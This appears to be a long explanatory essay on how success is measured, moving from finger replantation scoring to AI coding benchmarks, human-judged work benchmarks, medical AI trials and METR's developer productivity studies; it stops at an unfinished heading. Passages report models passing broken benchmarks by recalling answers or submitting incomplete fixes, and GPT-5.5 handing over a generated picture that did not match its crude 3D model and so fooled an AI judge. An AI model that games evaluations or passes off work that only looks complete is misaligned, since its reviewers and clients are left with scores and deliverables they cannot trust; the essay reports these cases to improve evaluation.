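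Chung, Heiman and colleagues (2025) used survival to rate surgeons in *Proficiency and Difficulty Scoring Tools for Finger Replantation*, a study known as PRAISE. Kevin Chung had earlier led FRANCHISE, which compared patients' function, and he chose survival here because he was answering a different question. PRAISE covered 653 completely or partly severed digits that 65 surgeons treated at hospitals in the United States, India and Singapore. Treatment counted as a success if the digit was alive after one month, which was true of 70% of all the digits and 58% of the completely severed ones.

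A raw survival rate would penalise surgeons who take on hard cases, so PRAISE first gives each digit a difficulty score. A partly severed finger with no other risk factors scores 1. Complete severing multiplies the score by 2.03, smoking by 1.22, injury to more than one digit by 1.49 and crushing by 1.16, so a smoker's crushed and completely severed finger, one of several, scores about 4.3. The surgeon's proficiency score is then:

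proficiency = (sum of difficulty scores for successes − sum of 1 ÷ difficulty for failures) ÷ number of digits

A surgeon who attempts two fingers of difficulty 4 and saves one scores (4 − 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 1.9. A surgeon who saves two fingers of difficulty 1 scores 1. Turning away hard cases would therefore usually lower a surgeon's score, whereas it would raise their survival rate. But the score still excludes the patients whom surgeons turned away, and the hospitals had no common rule for deciding whom to treat.

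To test the score, Chung and colleagues calculated it from the earlier half of each surgeon's cases and compared it with success in the later half. Each extra point was associated with 46% higher odds of success (95% confidence interval 2% to 110%), after adjustment for difficulty and other factors. The scores were not very stable, with a correlation of 0.27 between the two halves. Some surgeons had treated just two digits, too few to judge their performance.

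The researchers counted the twelve digits with no recorded result as alive, reasoning that anyone with a mummified finger would have seen a doctor. That is a reasonable assumption about survival, but it wouldn't work for function, because people live with stiff, numb fingers for years. The proficiency score also did not predict complications, which included stiffness and further surgery. A hospital that used the score to choose surgeons would still have to check separately how well patients' fingers worked.

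## AI work that passes the tests and AI work that people accept

Software developers can check code about as quickly as a surgeon can check a finger for blood flow. They write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. AI companies have relied heavily on these tests to show how well their models write software. But code can work and still be something nobody wants to maintain, and since 2025 researchers have tried to measure how often that happens.

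### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from records on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug in a shared project describes it in a post called an issue. Another programmer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the patch into the project.

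OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user noticed that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The AI model receives this complaint, along with all of Django's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, so here it would try a username that ends in a line break. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, so a patch that rejects every username gets no credit. The model has no access to either set, and it solves the task only if every test passes.

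Jimenez and colleagues filtered about 90,000 patches down to 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human programmer's fix changed 33 of them on average. Anthropic's model Claude 2 had the best score at launch, 1.96%. OpenAI later asked engineers to weed out unfair tasks, and in 2024 it published 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%.

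### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Tests check what code does when it runs, but not whether another programmer could follow it, whether its author documented it, or whether it fits the way the rest of the project is written. Maintainers care about all of these because they will have to change the code later.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, first compared tests with human judgement in August 2025. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. One issue asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The model's patches passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

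Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects expect of any new code. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make one of these four patches fit to merge. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the 11 that had failed. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole job, so a patch that passed the tests was a useful start. But four patches are very few, and METR's own staff judged them.

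For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

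The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although all of them were already part of the projects, so acceptance is evidently a noisy measure. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore scores 50%.

METR's averages imply that, out of every 100 attempts by these models, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23. As with replanted fingers, multiplying the 58% pass rate by the 40% useful share gives 23% success per attempt. Dividing the 23 by 0.68 raises it to 34, which leaves a gap of 24 points between passing and acceptance. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Over that range, the gap would be between about 16 and 29 points.

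The maintainers rejected patches partly over style, but also because some did not fix the reported problem and others broke something else. METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers.

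METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. It's hard to guess whether the gap has grown or shrunk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which would narrow the gap. But METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, though those signs mostly disappeared when it counted only models that had been the best of their time.

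### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of problems with the benchmark that had little to do with readable code. It had asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In some, a correct patch would fail unless it matched a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as calling a new function "get_annotation". In others, the issue described one bug but the tests covered three.

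About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved every fair task and no others would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that only 5 to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI's engineers looked only at tasks that were hard for o3, so their 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, but the 82 tasks alone exceed Epoch AI's estimate.

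This matters for METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one exception. Both findings can be right, since a weak model usually fails because its code is wrong. As models improve, they solve more of the tasks with fair tests, so faulty tests account for more of the remaining failures.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The SWE-bench projects are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with hints about particular tasks, each recalled details of the task or the human fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

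OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can't score above 70% by passing only the sound ones, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Lax tests can let an incomplete fix pass. Models can also pass by copying, which had already led one company to drop the benchmark from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

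### Judging the finished work

Most work doesn't come with tests that a computer can run. Two benchmarks from 2025 rely on people to judge the finished product instead.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Another expert in the same occupation compares unlabeled versions by an AI model and a professional, and decides which is better. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most bought from freelancers. Evaluators decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

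| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, floor plans, video, audio, data analysis |
| Average time for a professional | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | The AI's version is as good as the professional's, or better | A client would accept the AI's version, and it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
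| Latest score | About 74% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The latest Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scores have risen since launch partly because the center gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before delivery. Developers have released stronger models since both of these latest scores, including GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ran on GDPval tasks in September.

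GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the large difference in scores probably comes from the kind of work rather than the question being asked. Models do well at reports, for example, but poorly at designing engagement rings. How long the work takes people seems to matter less than expected, since models did no worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, although they did do worse on longer tasks in GDPval.

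Work that loses a comparison with an expert's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated the losing work "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. About 3% of the losses, or under 2% of all its work, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A company deciding whether to use the model might care more about how often it fails catastrophically than about how often it beats an expert.

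Someone also has to find the bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if the model's version is worse:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time. Checking its work took an expert 109 minutes, and doing the task unaided took 404. If the expert redoes every task GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who used it this way would work only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster working alone. The formula understates the models' usefulness, since it assumes the expert starts again even when the AI's version was usable.

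### The case for tests

Human judgement takes a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour. That adds up to about 2,000 hours per model, roughly a year's work for one person. By contrast, a developer can rerun software tests on every new version of a model without anyone reading the code.

People also disagree about AI work. Pairs of GDPval experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the AI work was plainly not good enough.

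Appearance can also sway human judges. Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval at launch partly because its documents and slides looked good, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The experts may also have guessed which version came from an AI, since one of the models, Grok, sometimes referred to itself by name. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that people comparing answers may favour wordy or confident ones over accurate ones. Software tests don't measure style, which is a weakness when maintainers have to read the code but an advantage when all that matters is whether it works.

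The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators'. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge would notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D file.

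The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order. An easy measure can be good enough for comparing two models even when its scores are much too high, just as survival is good enough for comparing two ways of joining a vein. METR likewise allows that SWE-bench can be good enough for comparing models, but objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

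### Acceptance as a forecast

A maintainer who merges a patch is predicting that it will work and won't cause trouble later, but that prediction can be wrong. A patch can pass the tests and get the maintainer's approval with a security hole that goes unnoticed for a year. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which nearly 40% of AI-written programs had security weaknesses, although the systems that wrote them did well on coding benchmarks.

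Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the quality of the work is the wrong thing to measure. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the AI, and they want researchers to track that change over time. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure this. The definition suits a pupil with an AI tutor better than a client who has ordered a floor plan, because the client wants a plan in which the bathroom fits and may not mind learning nothing about how to draw one. When people hand over a task entirely, it makes more sense to track what happens to the work than how the person's abilities change.

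The Remote Labor Index leaves out some of the work for which follow-up matters most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as changing a website to rank higher in search results. A client could accept that work on delivery and learn only later whether it had brought any visitors. The exclusion is reasonable, since a benchmark that takes six months to score would be out of date before it was finished. But a high score would be weak evidence of how well an AI does work whose value appears late.

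Both benchmarks also give the model complete instructions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean AI could take over a whole profession. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

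The standard for acceptance may change too. Maintainers want readable code because people have to read it. If AI agents eventually do most of the maintenance, some of the faults METR's reviewers found may stop mattering, although METR thinks tidy, documented code will probably stay useful as projects grow.

Acceptance is therefore a better proxy than a test score, but it is still a proxy. It resembles a surgeon's examination of a replanted hand at the end of therapy, which reveals much more than the hand's colour did in the first week but happens before the patient has gone back to work with it. The software equivalent of asking the patient a year later would be to check what happened to the merged patches, including how many of them had to be repaired or removed. Projects already record every change to their code, so this would not be expensive. The results would need careful interpretation,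 because a patch that nobody has touched for a year may be sound, or it may be in a part of the program that nobody uses.

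## Medical AI: exam scores, people using the system and patients' health

Doctors routinely follow patients after a treatment to see whether it worked, and a few researchers have now done the same with AI. They can measure a medical AI system at three levels: whether it answers medical questions correctly, whether people make better decisions with its help, and whether patients' health improves. Most of the evidence on language models comes from the first level, which is the quickest to measure.

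### Correct answers

Language models match or beat doctors on written case descriptions. These cases are easier than a real consultation because the writer has already picked out most of the facts that matter.

HealthBench, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025, is a richer test than a multiple-choice exam because a model writes a full answer to a health question. A grader then compares the answer with what clinicians wanted to see. The grader can be another AI model, but it may use different criteria from a clinician. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares AI judges with clinicians on HealthBench and a similar dataset. In one case, apparently about exercise in pregnancy, both judged an answer incomplete, the clinician because it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, and the AI judge because it lacked warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.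 Even with good grading, HealthBench measures only the first level, because nobody has to act on the answer.

Scores may not hold for the product people use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, a programming interface that lets software send it questions. Most people use a chatbot, to which the company adds hidden instructions and settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions both ways in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

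Wang and colleagues tried adding leaked or published versions of the hidden instructions to the API questions, but this did not reliably close the gap. They couldn't be certain that both routes used exactly the same model, because companies don't reveal this. They also used general benchmarks, so the gap for health questions could be larger or smaller.

A larger failure involved a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, an older kind of AI, had done well in its developer's own tests, but Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research showing that it missed 67% of cases and raised false alarms on many other patients.

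### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a study of the second level with Adam Mahdi's lab at the University of Oxford. A preprint appeared in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. The researchers wrote scenarios covering ten medical conditions and gave them directly to the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, 56% of the time.

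The researchers then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers either to discuss the scenarios with one of these models or to use any other method they liked. Volunteers with a chatbot identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. In the control group, where most people used a search engine, more than 40% identified the condition. The chatbot users would probably have done better without the chatbots, but if the study had had no control group, 35% might have looked like a modest benefit.

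Information was lost in both directions. Volunteers tended to give the model a few details at a time and sometimes left out the one that mattered. Partial or irrelevant details easily skewed the models' answers. Even when a model named the right condition, some volunteers ignored it. Failures at each step compound. If three steps each worked 70% of the time, independently of one another, the right diagnosis would get through all three only 34% of the time.

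Two volunteers were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and received advice to get immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache" and received a reply suggesting a migraine and rest in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache came on.

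These volunteers were acting out somebody else's illness. Real patients might do better, because a person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has more reason to take good advice.

The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Mahdi doubts that more medical knowledge would have helped, since the models already had plenty. Newer models can still answer too soon. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models with the second half of a user's last message cut off. GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without saying that important information might be missing. A Claude Opus model made no serious mistake of this kind in 50 attempts, so not all new models have this problem.

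Chatbots seem to diagnose more accurately when they ask more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four were set up to draw out more information. The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if one of its five suggested diagnoses matched what a healthcare provider had told the user. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. The versions differed in their instructions, so the improvement didn't depend on a better model.

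The SymptomAI study addresses only half of the problem the Oxford study found. It shows that a chatbot can get better information out of people, but doesn't test whether they then make better decisions. It also had no control group without AI.

Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from a model either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

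Students in another trial gained much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 68 students chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without. None of the unaided students correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare disease of the blood vessels. A student with no idea what is wrong may accept a model's suggestion more readily than a physician who already has a theory. That would help when the model is right but be dangerous when it is wrong.

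### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their work during a visit. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, the software sends it to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with advice the clinician can ignore. Red comes with a warning the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

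*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reduction in treatment errors is about one for every 14 visits.

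OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers, but the panel was blinded, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether the same notes contained an error. This disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect but is unlikely to create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians judged notes rather than patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who examines a patient carefully but writes little can seem careless to someone reading the notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may come from fuller notes.

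In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Other physicians, from a university and a teaching hospital, rated some of the plans from the notes alone.

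The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the model's feedback. Physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that would bring their plan closer to the physician's, so their review did little to filter out the bad ones.

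The Kano result shows that expert readers can prefer a plan that is no better for the patient. It doesn't prove that Penda's improvement failed to help patients, because the tools and staff were different. Users' opinions can also mislead. The health workers in Kano overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, and every Penda clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey thought it had improved their care.

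*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a Google tool on 5,960 American adults. People who used the tool were more likely to feel prepared for a doctor's appointment and confident about what to ask. But the researchers surveyed them immediately after their conversation with it, so the answers don't show whether the appointments went better.

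### Did more patients recover?

Penda phones its patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. In Korom's study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Follow-up was much better in this trial, as researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days and lost touch with fewer than 1%. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so it measured errors as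 well as health.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These raw rates are hard to compare because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease, but the interval also includes no benefit and a slight increase.

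The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

### Why fewer errors may not change recovery

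Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. A cold goes away even if the clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic, and some patients may prefer to get one. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, probably because the first group got the medicine they wanted. Asking patients is essential for learning whether a replanted finger hurts, but it's a poor way to find out whether someone needed an antibiotic.

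AI Consult prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have kept a patient from feeling better, preventing them would help about 0.36% of patients and lower the share still unwell from 4.3% to about 3.9%. The difference Korom and colleagues observed was only slightly larger, and a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to detect even that. They had follow-up answers from fewer than 8,000 in each.

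Agweyu's trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners sized it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The best estimate from the results is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A trial would need about 32,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, by the usual formula and with the planners' allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues, whose trial had six deaths, estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

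The mistakes most worth catching may also take longer than two weeks to harm a patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult advised checking his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If Njeri had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine after 14 days, and the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

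It is also possible that AI Consult does little for patients' health. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of its red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and may have shared what they learned, which would hide some of the benefit. Penda's care was already better organised than most, so the tool might help more elsewhere. The trial can't separate these explanations from the simpler one that better notes don't make people healthier.

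There is little other evidence at the third level. *Application of AI in Hypertension Health Education*, a review of 24 studies, found that some had measured blood pressure, but few of those used language models. The language-model studies mostly checked whether the information was accurate.

A clinic may not need proof of better health before using a cheap tool. The model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it really prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8, not counting software and staff. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, after adjustment for clinic and clinician. Given these figures, there is a reasonable case for using AI Consult where clinicians can check its advice, but not for telling patients that it will make them healthier.

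## The time and effort AI demands of its users

Penda's clinicians had to stop and read AI Consult's warnings, and most AI tools also take up their users' time. A user has to describe the task, wait for the result, check it, and correct it or start again if it is wrong. An AI user repeats this work with every task, whereas a patient goes through rehabilitation once for a replanted finger.

### When handing over a task saves time

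Suppose, as an invented example, that a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an AI system takes 10 minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of checking. As in the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, the person does the task by hand if the AI fails. If p is the probability that the AI succeeds:

expected time = 10 + 15 + 60 × (1 − p)

The task takes 25 minutes if the AI succeeds and 85 if it fails, because the user then has to spend 60 minutes doing it by hand. On average, the AI saves time only if p, its probability of success, is greater than 25/60, or about 42%. This threshold is the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand, so it rises quickly as checking gets slower.

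| Checking time | Success rate needed to save time | Expected time if the AI succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25% | 27 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 42% | 37 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 52 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 100% | 72 minutes |

If checking takes 50 minutes, even a perfect AI saves no time, because the person has to spend an hour finding out that the work is right.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. This METR measure fits into the same formula. With a model whose time horizon is one hour, the example task would take 55 minutes on average, saving five minutes.

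Like the GDPval formula, the example treats failed work as worthless. If the person could repair it in 30 minutes, the task would take at most 55 minutes, and the AI would save time even if it never got the task completely right. But repairs can take longer than starting again, especially if the person first has to work out what the AI did.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of the time and effort AI demands of its users. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects the developers had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task.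 The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and recorded how long they worked on each, including time spent on changes after another programmer reviewed the work.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. If a task took an hour without AI, they would have thought it took 48 minutes with AI, when it actually took 71. Their forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't generally bad at estimating time.

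Becker and colleagues studied screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, together about nine minutes of a 71-minute task. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster. A person could reasonably prefer an easier hour and ten minutes to a harder hour, but these developers didn't know the work was taking longer.

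The developers knew their projects very well, which helps explain the slowdown. An expert can do a task quickly without AI, so the AI has to succeed more often before it saves any time. The slowdown was greater on the tasks developers knew best. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the AI often lacked background knowledge that the developers had never written down. Becker and colleagues noted that people working on small new projects, or with unfamiliar code, might save a lot of time.

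Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor METR supplied, before the trial, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest. At an event recorded by AI Engineer, an audience member recalled a Meta presentation describing a J-shaped curve, in which a new tool slows people down before it saves them time. METR found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so any such initial slowdown would have to last longer than that.

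Earlier studies had found that AI made programmers faster. In one, it cut the time for a coding task by 56%, but the task was to write a very simple web server, which is short, self-contained and probably similar to code in the model's training data. Studies of real work found 14 to 51% more output, measured in lines of code or numbers of changes. In METR's trial, developers took longer with AI but wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so counting lines would have made AI look like a large improvement.

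The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers who took part mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. One of them wrote soon afterwards, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The trial still shows that experienced people can use a tool for many hours and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

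### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and including 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

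Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, it can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the tenth, the trial will show no time saved. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

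The bias had existed to some extent before. The participant who warned against citing the 2025 trial had also held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. But it had become worse, partly because METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much the missing tasks and developers might affect the result. Its estimates of time savings range from 5% to 25%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so the 25% figure indicates how large the bias could be and is not a best guess.

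Surgeons' beliefs hindered a randomised trial of replantation, but in METR's case the participants themselves objected to working without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps them, but the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about this. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of them might refuse.

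Developers' time has also become harder to measure because many now start an AI agent, a program that works through a task by itself, and do something else while it runs. If an agent runs for an hour while the developer works on another task, the developer's time on the agent's task is only the time spent on instructions and checking. Participants told METR that they found it difficult to separate this time from the agent's running time.

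### OpenAI's research tasks

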